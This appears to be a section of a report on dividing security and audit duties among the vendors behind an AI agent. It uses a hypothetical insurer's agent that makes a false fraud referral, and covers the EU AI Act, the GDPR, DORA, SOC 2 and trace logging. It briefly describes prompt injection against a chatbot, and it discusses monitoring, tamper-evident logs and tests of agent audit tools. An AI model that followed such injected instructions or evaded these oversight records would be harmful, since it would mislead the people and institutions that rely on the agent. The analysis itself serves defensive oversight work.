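Better defaults are the right lesson from both thefts, and AWS and Snowflake each moved toward them afterwards. But Google's offer includes less than its name suggests. Google does not commit to covering any of its customers' losses, and the policy's insurers would pay for whatever it covers. Google's ready-made configuration also covers only Google's part of a system, while the insurer's agent combines services from six companies, each with its own defaults.

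### The versions for AI services and agents

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers. The platform runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs, the application adds context and connects the model to other data and tools, and usage is what people do with the product. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. A customer that buys a finished assistant therefore leaves most security duties to Microsoft, while one that builds its own agent takes over the application layer and must inspect what passes to and from plugins and data connectors. Microsoft, which sells finished products, recommends starting with them for this reason. It always expects customers to set their own usage policies, review processes and training.

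AWS had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model by May 2026, according to CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Instead, AWS applies the general model to each product separately. For example, AWS sells an agent that tests customers' software for weaknesses, and it takes responsibility for that product's infrastructure, AI models and testing agents.

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, sorts agents into four levels by what they may do and how far they can act without approval. In its example of an agent that arranges meetings, the first-level agent only looks for free times, and the second-level agent asks before sending an invitation. At the third level, the agent books the meeting without approval once someone asks for it. At the fourth, it reads the summary of an earlier meeting, finds that six people agreed to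 meet on Friday, and books a time without being asked. The insurer's agent is at the third level because a customer's claim starts it and it refers the claim to the fraud team without approval.

For each level, AWS lists controls in six areas, including data, memory and state. Nearly all the controls in that area limit who may read or change something. None would test whether stored information is true, so they would not correct the fraud note. The matrix also does not specify which company should operate each control.

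The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, has made the most detailed attempt so far to divide duties for agents. Its framework expands the three-layer models of Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, to five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The framework's central rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

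CoSAI illustrates the rule with a company's chatbot that reveals personal data after a prompt injection, an attack in which someone slips instructions into the text a model reads. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting the chatbot's access to data. The company using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and having an incident response plan. After an attack, investigators can then check which of these controls failed instead of relying on vendors who blame each other.

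However, CoSAI departs from its own rule when it assigns accountability for the text in an agent's context. On a rented platform, the customer is accountable for the instructions and the agent provider for the prompts that call tools, but accountability is "Shared" for retrieved documents, which in the insurer's case include the original fraud note. The framework also shifts accountability as agents gain independence. The user is accountable when a person starts every action, the application developer is accountable at the next levels, and the developer and agent provider are accountable together at the highest levels. CoSAI sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties and tells companies to specify them in their contracts.

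### A duty matrix for the insurer

The matrix below combines Microsoft's rule that duties follow tasks with CoSAI's rule that each component has one accountable party. "Lead" marks that party, and a dash means a company has no particular duty.

| Item | Insurer | Agent platform | Model provider | Memory service | Retrieval-store host | Tool-server operator | Log service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
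| Instructions | Lead: writes and approves them | Delivers them unaltered | Trains the model to rank them above other text | – | – | – | – |
| Memory | Lead: decides what to save, corrects errors | Fetches only the right customer's records | – | Summarizes faithfully, keeps old versions | – | – | – |
| Retrieval store | Lead: checks the documents | Labels each passage with its source | – | – | Secures the documents, keeps old versions | – | – |
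| Tool descriptions | Approves the tool and any new wording | Blocks wording nobody has approved | Documents how easily hidden instructions mislead the model | – | – | Lead: describes the tool accurately, announces changes | – |
| Permissions | Lead: sets the limits | Enforces them at every step | – | Refuses unauthorized requests | Refuses unauthorized requests | Refuses unauthorized requests | Refuses unauthorized requests |
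| Logs | Lead: decides what to keep and for how long | Records every step | Discloses how long it keeps prompts | Records changes to memories | Records searches and edits | Records requests and results | Protects the records from alteration |

A matrix like this is most useful before the insurer signs any contracts, because the insurer can turn each cell into a contract term and learn early which terms a vendor refuses. Few standard contracts are likely to cover every cell. The duty to summarize faithfully, for instance, goes well beyond the usual promise to keep data secure and available.

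The insurer leads on five of the six rows. That is fair for instructions and permissions, which it sets, and for claim files that its staff write. It is less fair for memory, because the insurer would answer for sentences that a vendor's software generated, probably without seeing how. Snowflake's customers were in a similar position with their sign-in rules.

The tool-server operator is also hard to place in the existing frameworks. The nearest of CoSAI's eight roles is the "data provider", which checks the quality and tracks the origin of the data it supplies. That role fits a company that returns repair prices, but it doesn't cover the tool description that the company also writes for the model to read.

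### Why an agent's duties do not stack

Cloud providers and customers can divide duties by layer because the way each layer works mostly doesn't depend on the content of the others. A storage service protects a file whatever it contains, and a customer's documents don't affect how AWS patches its machines. An agent platform, by contrast, puts text from several vendors into a single context, and any of that text can affect what the model does next. One vendor can therefore change how another vendor's component behaves without modifying that component.

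Suppose the company that prices car repairs wants to know about earlier damage to the car, so it adds a sentence to its tool description asking for "any history relevant to the claim". The wording is accurate, the company announces the change, and the insurer approves it. The model then starts copying the line about fraud from the customer's memory record into its repair requests. The accusation has reached another company, although every organization has carried out the duty in its cell.

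Responsibility for the fraud referral is harder to assign than it appears from the matrix. The insurer failed to check the document, so it bears the first part of the blame. If the memory service left out a doubt recorded in the document, the service failed too. But the model might have made the referral only because it found two mentions of fraud that appeared to come from separate sources. In that case the cause is the combination of the two mentions, which no row in the matrix covers and no company is in charge of.

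A new version of the model can have the same effect. If it gives more weight to stored memories than the old version did, the insurer's tested instructions will produce different decisions even though nobody has edited them.

The cloud was never perfectly layered either. Capital One's firewall and AWS's metadata service were far more dangerous together than either was alone. With agents, though, such interactions are part of normal operation, because the deployer wants the model to act on what it reads. AWS concedes much of this when it writes that agents turn security "from a boundary problem to a continuous monitoring and control challenge", whereas a shared-responsibility model works by drawing boundaries.

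One fix would be to add duties covering whatever passes between companies. CoSAI has started to do this by requiring that context, tool outputs and retrieved documents passed between agents meet the same controls as data directly from users. In the insurer's case, the memory service would have to preserve expressions of doubt and name the source document, and the model provider would have to give notice before replacing a model. The platform would label both mentions of fraud to show that they had a common origin.

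The other fix is to make one company responsible for the combination. The agent platform is the best-placed vendor, because it assembles the context and could run test claims every time a supplier changes something. But it would probably refuse to guarantee the behaviour of documents and tools it didn't choose. The insurer will usually have to take responsibility, because it chose them and is the only party with a contract covering each part. It can do this only if the vendors tell it about their changes and let it test them.

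### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, will make some of this cooperation compulsory. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system and each supplier of a part must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article in July 2026 to expressly include AI models among the parts, alongside AI systems, tools, services, components and processes.

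This wording is broad enough for most of the matrix. An agreement could require a tool-server operator to announce new descriptions, or a memory service to disclose how it summarizes. But the agreement only has to be between the provider and each supplier, and need not create duties between suppliers. Companies that make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they release a general-purpose AI model. A company that publishes a tool server's code for others to run would therefore have no duty to sign an agreement, though one that runs the server as a paid service probably would.

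The bigger limit is that Article 25(4) covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling car claims. So the article probably doesn't cover the insurer's agent, even though the agent can hold up a payment over a false accusation. The article would apply if the insurer used the same agent to price health cover for individuals.

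A company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider under the Act. The insurer might do this by using a general-purpose agent to price health cover. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so vendors have a strong incentive to include that ban in their standard terms.

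The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, just before they were due to apply in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Act now takes effect in these stages.

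| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
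| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union wrote that exemption with individual units of a fixed product in mind, and it fits agents awkwardly. A health insurer's pricing agent could go on sale in November 2027 and behave quite differently a year later because of new memories, documents and tool descriptions. If regulators treat these additions as ordinary data rather than part of the design, the agent's suppliers might never have to sign an agreement under Article 25(4).

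## Getting the right to inspect a vendor

The insurer can inspect its vendors without waiting for the AI Act. Data protection law already lets it audit every processor, and EU financial law gives banks and insurers a stronger right. Regulators can inspect vendors too, and the customer can ask the insurer for her own data. These rights cover different things, and most of them lead to evidence about a vendor's general practices rather than about the one false note behind the complaint.

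### What each party can demand

| Who asks | Whom they can ask | What they can obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, as controller under the GDPR | Its processors | Proof of compliance, audits and inspections, help with answering people's requests | No right over data that a vendor controls itself, or over a vendor with no role under the GDPR |
| Insurer, as a financial company under DORA | Suppliers of digital services that support important functions | Access, inspection, audit and copies of key documents, even where no personal data are involved | The insurer must get the terms into each contract |
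| Data protection regulator | Controllers and processors | Information, personal data and entry to premises | It chooses its cases, and has little hold over companies abroad |
| EU financial supervisors | Providers they have designated as critical | Information, investigations and inspections | They look for risks to the financial system |
| Customer | Insurer | A copy of her data, its source and who received it | She cannot inspect a vendor |

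The controller's right comes from Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR. Every processor contract must require the processor to provide all information needed to show that it meets its duties under Article 28, and to allow audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. The insurer can therefore ask the memory service to prove that it acts only on instructions and deletes data when told to. The insurer would find it harder to demand an explanation of how the service turned "possible fraud, not confirmed" into "history of fraud", although it could argue that changing the meaning of records violates the insurer's instructions.

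For a single complaint, Article 28(3)(e) may be more useful. It requires the processor to help the controller answer people's requests about their own data, so the insurer can ask the memory service for everything it holds on this customer without arranging an audit.

A regulator can inspect a vendor without a contract. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can order a processor to provide information, carry out a data protection audit, and obtain access to premises and equipment. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO call people in for interviews and require a company to commission an expert's report. These are the strongest powers in the table, but a regulator is unlikely to use them for a case involving one car door.

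The customer's right of access under Article 15 lets her ask the insurer for a copy of her data and any available information about where they came from. The insurer normally has one month to reply. The EU Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that she can usually learn the names of the companies that received her data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish bank's customer wanted to know who had looked at his account, and the court held that he could learn the dates and purposes of the searches but not, as a rule, the employees' names. The AEPD adds that an access request may also cover prompts written by an agent's users.

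The customer's right is narrower than the insurer's, but it bears more directly on her case. A proper reply to her request would include the line in the agent's memory, which the insurer would have to get from its vendor. If the agent made the decision without meaningful human involvement, she could also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from an automated credit check, the court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. The insurer might argue that its fraud team made the real decision, but that argument would be weak if the team nearly always followed the agent.

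### Reports in place of visits

Few companies send an auditor to a vendor's offices. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), a controller may instead check a vendor through a questionnaire, the vendor's documents, public information, or certificates and audit reports from trustworthy third parties. The controller must repeat the check at appropriate intervals, and may rely only on guarantees that the vendor can demonstrate to the controller's satisfaction.

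A software vendor is most likely to offer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the vendor's controls under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists any exceptions the accountant found. Every SOC 2 report must cover security. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy, or "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

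A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as removing former employees' accounts. An auditor who issues a clean report assumes that the customer operates them. If the memory service's list includes checking stored memories for errors, the service has in effect told the insurer that nobody else is doing it.

A certificate from a scheme approved under Article 42 of the GDPR carries formal weight, but it is only one element of proof. SOC 2 is not such a scheme. A SOC 2 report can still be good evidence, but the insurer has to read it to find out what the accountant tested.

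Contracts often limit audits as well. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Audits and processing* allows the vendor's customer one audit request in any 12 months. That is reasonable for routine security reviews, but an insurer that used its audit in March might have none left when one of its own customers complains in May. Long notice periods can do more damage, because if the contract requires 30 days' notice, OpenAI may already have deleted its monitoring copies when the auditor arrives. The insurer should therefore ask for exceptions to both limits after an incident, a complaint or a regulator's request. It should also ask that the vendor be required to preserve the relevant records as soon as the insurer gives notice.

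In a pooled audit, several customers send one team to the vendor and share the results. A group of European banks and insurers, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, has examined large cloud providers this way. The members share the cost and can afford specialists none of them would hire alone, and the vendor answers each question once. But the team has to ask questions that interest every member, so it could test how a memory service merges records in general but would hardly look at one policyholder's file.

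### The companies behind the vendor

If the agent platform hires the other five vendors, the insurer has a contract only with the platform. The platform must pass on data protection duties to those vendors, including the duty to allow audits, in substance if not in the same words. Usually, though, the insurer will have to ask the platform to use its audit right on the insurer's behalf. The European Commission's standard clauses give the controller a direct claim on a sub-processor if the processor disappears or becomes insolvent, but only to end the contract and have the data erased or returned.

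The insurer can also ask to see the platform's contracts with its sub-processors. The EDPB derives this from the audit right, and the standard clauses let the processor black out business secrets before sharing the contracts. The insurer should have a process for checking a sample of these contracts, and should ask for the relevant one after a data breach. The EDPB adds that clauses alone cannot prove that anyone follows them.

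SOC 2 reports have a gap at the same point, because a vendor may leave its suppliers out of the report. Accountants call this the carve-out method. The platform's report could then describe how it monitors the memory service without covering the memory service's controls. The insurer would need a second report from the memory service, and perhaps a third from the company that hosts it.

### What DORA adds for banks and insurers

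The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is an EU law meant to keep financial companies running when their technology fails. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, the law covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies, and any outside company that supplies them with cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a technology provider. The car insurer is therefore covered if it operates in the EU, unless it is small enough to be exempt.

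DORA requires every technology contract to include certain terms, including where the supplier will process data, how the customer gets the data back, and when the customer may terminate. It requires more if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the customer's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. Paying claims is very probably such a function for an insurer. If so, the contract must give the insurer, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and the supplier must cooperate fully during inspections. Other terms or policies may not impede these rights, so a cap of one audit a year is hard to reconcile with the law.

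Supplementary EU rules from 2024 allow pooled audits and certificates for these services, but a financial company may not rely on certificates and vendors' reports alone over time. It must also check that they cover the systems and controls that matter to it, and have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope. An insurer could use that right to ask for the memory service's next audit to include a test of whether summaries keep expressions of doubt.

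DORA also requires each financial company to keep a register of its technology contracts and make it available to its regulator. For critical or important functions, the register must include the main subcontractors, so it can show suppliers that a list of processors would omit, such as a tool server that receives only photographs of car doors. However, an unknown tool that an agent picks for a single request may fall outside the register, because DORA defines technology services as ones supplied on an ongoing basis.

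The EU's three financial supervisory authorities also started from the data in the registers when they decided which providers to supervise directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a note by the law firm, says the choice rests on four criteria: how badly a provider's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much they depend on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

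The authorities named the first 19 on 18 November 2025:

| Main business | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Consulting and outsourced IT | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

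Each provider has a lead overseer, which can demand information, investigate and inspect. A provider that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer's recommendations are not binding, but if a provider ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial companies to stop using it.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the first list. An insurer that rents their models through a large cloud provider has a supervised company in the chain, but one that buys directly may not. All four criteria favour large companies, so small memory services and tool-server operators will probably never qualify. An insurer's right to inspect them depends mostly on its contract.

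### How terms differ between three vendors

The first row below uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules on how long they keep data. The other rows list what the insurer can realistically expect from each kind of vendor on standard terms, and what it should try to add.

| Term | Large model provider | Memory service | Small tool-server operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | OpenAI: monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic: no conversation content by default, but 30 days for its most capable models | Stored conversations usually stay until the customer deletes them, as they do with both companies' hosted products | Whatever the operator decides |
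| Audit | Independent reports first, and a visit only if they fall short | A report if the company has paid for one; otherwise a questionnaire | Often no report, and perhaps no processor contract |
| Notice of changes | New sub-processors, and the retirement of old models | New sub-processors; changes to how it summarizes only if the contract requires it | New sub-processors if it is a processor; new tool descriptions may appear without notice |
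| Term worth adding | Produce or preserve the text of a particular request while it still exists | Keep earlier versions, and name the session behind each memory | Keep requests and results for an agreed period |

The model provider will have the best paperwork and be the least willing to change it for one insurer. The tool-server operator may have no paperwork, but its engineer might answer a question the same day. The memory service needs the most attention because it keeps personal data the longest and rewrites it.

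Any such comparison goes out of date quickly. The AEPD warns that online services often change their terms unilaterally, and sometimes change the service itself without notice. It tells controllers to review the terms at the start and throughout an agent's life, and suggests that an agent could monitor them. That would help, provided a person at the insurer decides what to do when the terms get worse.

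### What a certificate leaves out

Even if all six vendors had clean reports, the agent would still send the customer's claim to the fraud team. An accountant examining the memory service checks, for example, whether it limits which employees can read stored memories. The accountant samples records to see whether that control worked, and has no reason to open this customer's record or check whether the line about fraud is true.

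Processing integrity comes closest, since it concerns accuracy. But the accountant measures accuracy against what the vendor has promised. If the memory service promises only to extract useful information from conversations, a summary that drops the words "not confirmed" might pass. And no single vendor's report would cover the combined effect of the two mentions of fraud.

The EDPB says that hiring processors should not leave people less protected than they would be if the controller did the work itself. A certificate also falls short of this test. An insurer running the whole agent on its own computers could open the memory record and the logs on the day of the complaint. If outsourcing leaves the insurer with a certificate but no records, the customer is worse off. The EDPB was writing about vendors' guarantees in general, not agents, but its reasoning supports a right to particular records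 as well as reports.

The ICO has reached a similar position on online advertising, where personal data pass through long chains of agencies, publishers and technology companies. Its *AdTech 3.0* calls for a company to understand and oversee the systems it buys as well as those it builds. The company should know what information enters a system and which inferences affect the advertisements a person sees, including any that reveal sensitive matters such as health. A certificate rarely covers this information or these inferences, which in the insurer's case are the contents of the agent's context and the line that the memory service inferred from an old conversation.

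*AdTech 3.0* also mentions a way to reduce inspection. Some new advertising systems use fewer intermediaries or give them less access to personal information, though the ICO cautions that these benefits depend on the design. An insurer that buys the platform, memory and retrieval store from one company has fewer vendors to audit, but that company can see more of each customer's file.

Testing can supply some of what certificates lack. Where an agent could seriously affect people, the AEPD wants controllers to gather evidence beyond the formal requirements, by running tests and studying incidents that other controllers have reported. One of its methods is "golden testing", which compares a system's output with a reference result known to be correct. The insurer could invent a customer whose file reads "possible fraud, not confirmed", run a claim for her, and check whether the memory still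 marks the fraud as unconfirmed and what the agent does next. It could repeat the test whenever a vendor announces a change, and periodically in case a vendor changes something without announcing it.

A test would be cheaper than a visit and more likely to catch the fault in the insurer's case. However, an agent may handle the same claim differently on two runs, so a test cannot establish what happened to the real customer on a particular day. To find that out, the insurer needs each vendor's records of what it received, stored and returned, and should secure the right to those records in its contracts.

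### The vendors' objections

Vendors have good reasons to keep some things secret. A model provider that explained exactly how it detects misuse would help people evade detection, and a memory service may fear that an auditor will pass its methods to a competitor. Redaction or an independent auditor bound to confidentiality can address most of these concerns. Where a company claims a trade secret against a person's request for an explanation, the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the company to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. These concerns carry little weight when an insurer requests its own records, because it can learn what the memory service stored about the insurer's customer without learning how the service's software works.

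Vendors also object that many customers share the same computers, so an auditor searching the logs might read another company's data. The vendor can run the search itself while the auditor watches, and hand over only the insurer's entries. If the vendor cannot separate one customer's records from another's, the auditor has found a serious problem. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect other customers' rights. According to Rijo, the ICO has called for evidence on session isolation, which keeps the data of one session apart from another's, and on tamper-evident logs, which are designed to reveal later changes to their entries.

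Cost is the most persuasive objection. A company with thousands of customers cannot host thousands of auditors, and a three-person firm that prices car doors may not be able to afford a SOC 2 report. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* reports a complaint that even having to know every sub-processor would overburden businesses, especially smaller ones, without really improving data protection. By the same complaint, the requirement would be unrealistic for cloud providers and their customers.

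That complaint underrates the list of names, since the insurer can't ask a company for records if it doesn't know the company exists. The vendors are largely right about site visits. The GDPR has no rule on who pays for an audit, so a vendor can charge for one, although a fee high enough to deter customers would defeat the purpose of Article 28(3)(h). Pooled audits spread the expense, and the EDPB accepts lighter checks where the risk is lower. A tool for exporting one person's records costs money to build, but every customer can then use it. The insurer can send the three-person firm less data about the customer, which leaves little to inspect.

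## Joining records from several vendors into one account

Suppose all six vendors give the insurer their records from the day its agent sent the customer's claim to the fraud team. The insurer has six files in different formats, the vendors' clocks differ by a few seconds, and only the agent platform's file contains the claim number. Before anyone can explain the referral, somebody has to work out which entries belong together, check whether anyone has altered them, and identify what is missing.

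### What the records must contain

For each step, the insurer needs to know what the model read, what it asked for, what happened next and who had allowed it.

| What to record | Who can best record it | What the insurer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context, in order | Agent platform | Whether the model read one mention of fraud or two |
| Version of the model | Model provider | Whether a new model changed the agent's decisions |
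| Versions of the instructions and tool descriptions | Agent platform | What the insurer had told the agent to do that day |
| Passages retrieved, with the version of each document | Retrieval-store host | Whether the note then read "not confirmed" |
| Memories fetched, with the source of each | Memory service | Whether the summary came from the same note |
| Tool calls and answers, including failed attempts | Agent platform and tool server | Whether the accusation reached another company |
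| Permissions and approvals | Agent platform | Whether the agent was free to refer the claim, and whether a person agreed |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a similar list and built software to record it. For every action, their recorder stores what the model proposed, which safety checks the platform applied, any human approval, the command that actually ran, and its effects. It also records which sources were in the context, the versions of the agent's software and, if another agent requested the action, that agent's identity and authority. It omits the model's written reasoning, partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. For each source, it stores a short digital fingerprint instead of the text. The insurer could use the fingerprint to prove which version of the claim file the agent had read, but only if the retrieval-store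 host had kept that version.

Separate labelled fields also make records easier to search. In one of the researchers' simulated incidents, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. The researchers chose the questions themselves and compared their recorder with plain text logs, which a good commercial logging product might outperform.

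*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for a sound investigation. Investigators must be able to recover each relevant action, see the whole course of the task, decide whether an action broke a rule, trace responsibility back through everyone involved, and trust that nobody has changed the records. If a rule depends on a field that nobody recorded, the other records can't show whether the agent followed it. Suppose the insurer forbids referrals based on unconfirmed suspicions. If the logs show which note the agent read but not the note's status at the time, the insurer can't tell whether the agent broke the rule.

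It is hard to measure how far current software falls short of these conditions. As an indirect measure, Nian and colleagues reported a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects for security faults, reasoning that a system that accepts unchecked input can't produce trustworthy records. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical, and nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends. But a project could fix all of these faults and still keep poor logs, so the count only loosely supports their pessimism about current software.

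Their evidence on how much record-keeping slows an agent is stronger. Their program checks each tool call against the deployer's rules and writes a signed record of it. In testing, it stopped all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so speed is a poor reason to go without records. However, the researchers built all the tools they tested and have not yet fully investigated a working agent.

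Even a complete record shows what the model read but not which part of it led to the decision. The insurer can test this by rerunning the step many times with the recorded context, then with one of the two mentions of fraud removed, then with both removed. If the model refers the claim in 18 of 20 runs with both mentions, 7 with one and none without them, the duplicate mention caused much of the effect. The test requires the exact context and the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired.

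### A shared number for each task

Engineers faced the problem of scattered records long before agents, because one click on a shopping site can set off requests to dozens of services. Their solution was to give each task a number and pass it along with every request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the body that sets many of the web's technical standards, defines the format. A service sends a line called `traceparent`, for example:

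`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The opening `00` is the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, a random number that stays the same for the whole task. The 16 characters after that identify the sender's own request, and each service replaces them before passing the line on. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded its part.

In the insurer's case, the agent platform creates a 32-character trace identifier when the claim arrives and sends it to the memory service, the retrieval-store host, the model provider and the tool server. Each one logs the identifier beside the number of the request it received. If the tool server requests the price of a door panel from another company, it should include the identifier. An investigator can later search every log for the identifier and use the request numbers to see which request led to which.

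W3C forbids personal data in these fields, so the identifier shouldn't contain the customer's name or claim number. The insurer must keep its own list matching claims to traces, or it won't be able to find the customer's records even if they are joined correctly.

Vendors also need to describe their work in the same terms. Many use the field names published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, which calls the record of one operation a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names the span for a model call after the operation and the requested model. The model name may be a general one that the provider later points to a newer model, so the insurer should also ask which exact version replied. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists fields for tool calls, such as the method and the protocol version. The project has since moved these fields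 to a separate set of conventions for generative AI. A vendor can fill in all these fields and still omit the text that the model read.

### What agent protocols require

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves a `traceparent` field in each message's metadata. Companies don't have to use the field, but if they do, its value must follow the W3C format. Developers were already sending trace identifiers this way, and the project wrote the convention down because different spellings of the field's name would have broken the links between logs.

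A draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends, but does not require, that clients such as the insurer's agent platform log their tool use for auditing. It requires tool servers to check inputs and control access, but not to keep logs. Clients and servers should normally give a name and software version, but the protocol doesn't verify them, so a log might attribute the repair estimate to a company that never supplied it.

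MCP also has a logging feature that lets a tool server send log messages to the client, but the project plans to remove it. Model Context Protocol (2026) advises new developers not to adopt it and recommends alternatives, including OpenTelemetry. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Other agent protocols have similar conventions. Cole proposed reserving the same field names in the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors, so that monitoring tools could follow a task across both protocols. Agent2Agent, which passes work between agents, gives each task an identifier that both agents can log, but such identifiers are useful only if the company at the other end keeps its records.

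### Where the chain breaks

W3C's tracing standard lets a service start a new trace instead of continuing the one it received, for example to stop outsiders from linking its requests. The platform's log and the tool server's log then have different trace IDs for the same request, and an investigator can easily connect them only if one of the companies recorded both.

Tracing can also fail silently. A software package listed on pkg.go.dev (2026) links MCP client and server requests into a single trace, but does nothing if the operator has turned off monitoring. The agent keeps working, so the missing records may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

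Many services record only a sample of their requests to save money. The sender can mark a trace for recording, but other services may ignore the mark. If six vendors each keep a random half of their requests, only one trace in 64 will be complete. If they all choose by trace identifier, they can keep the same half, and every trace in that half will be complete.

A dropped connection can cause a smaller mismatch. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the platform has to resend an interrupted request as a new one with a new number. The tool server may then have two estimates on file although the model received only one.

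In the insurer's case, the most important gap in the trace is at the agent's memory. A trace normally covers one task, but the accusation entered memory during the earlier session about the customer's policy, so the trace of the claim ends at a line in memory. An investigator could follow it further only if the memory service stored each line with the trace identifier of its original session and a reference to the document it came from. Neither MCP nor the W3C standard requires this.

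### How many traces are complete

Small gaps in each vendor's records can leave many traces incomplete. Suppose the trace of the referral has six steps, each at a different vendor, and each vendor has a usable record of 95% of its steps. If gaps at one vendor are independent of gaps at the others, about 74% of such traces (0.95 to the sixth power) will be complete. Explaining the fraud note also requires the trace of the earlier session. If that trace also has six steps, the chance that both are complete is about 54%. For 95% of single traces to be complete, each vendor would need usable records of just over 99% of its steps.

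Real gaps may not be independent. As many as 95% of traces could still be complete if the same network failure causes all six vendors to lose records of the same tasks, but the share drops to 70% if every vendor's gaps fall on different tasks. The records also differ in importance, since the insurer can explain the referral without the repair estimate but not without the context.

The account can lose more to expired records than to gaps in the records. Suppose the customer complains 20 days after the referral, and the vendors keep their records for these illustrative periods.

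| Vendor | Keeps its records for | Position on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | 7 days | Deleted 13 days ago |
| Retrieval-store host | 14 days | Deleted 6 days ago |
| Model provider | 30 days | 10 days left |
| Agent platform | 60 days | 40 days left |
| Memory service | 90 days | 70 days left |
| Log service | 180 days | 160 days left |

A trace stays complete only until its shortest-lived record expires. Here that took 7 days, so the trace had been incomplete for nearly two weeks when the customer complained. The log service still has the platform's account of each step, including the context, but the insurer can no longer check that account against the records of the tool server or the retrieval-store host.

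If the earlier session took place 45 days before the referral, it is now 65 days old, and the platform and the model provider have deleted their records of it. If the insurer then takes a month to answer the customer, the model provider will also delete its copy of the referral. The insurer should therefore ask every vendor to preserve its remaining records before the insurer starts on the explanation. It would be better for each vendor to send its records to the insurer's log service immediately, so that one retention period applies to all of them.

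### Logs that reveal tampering

The company that stores a record may also be at fault, so the insurer needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed the record. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte fingerprint for text of any length. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

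In a hash chain, the log service calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

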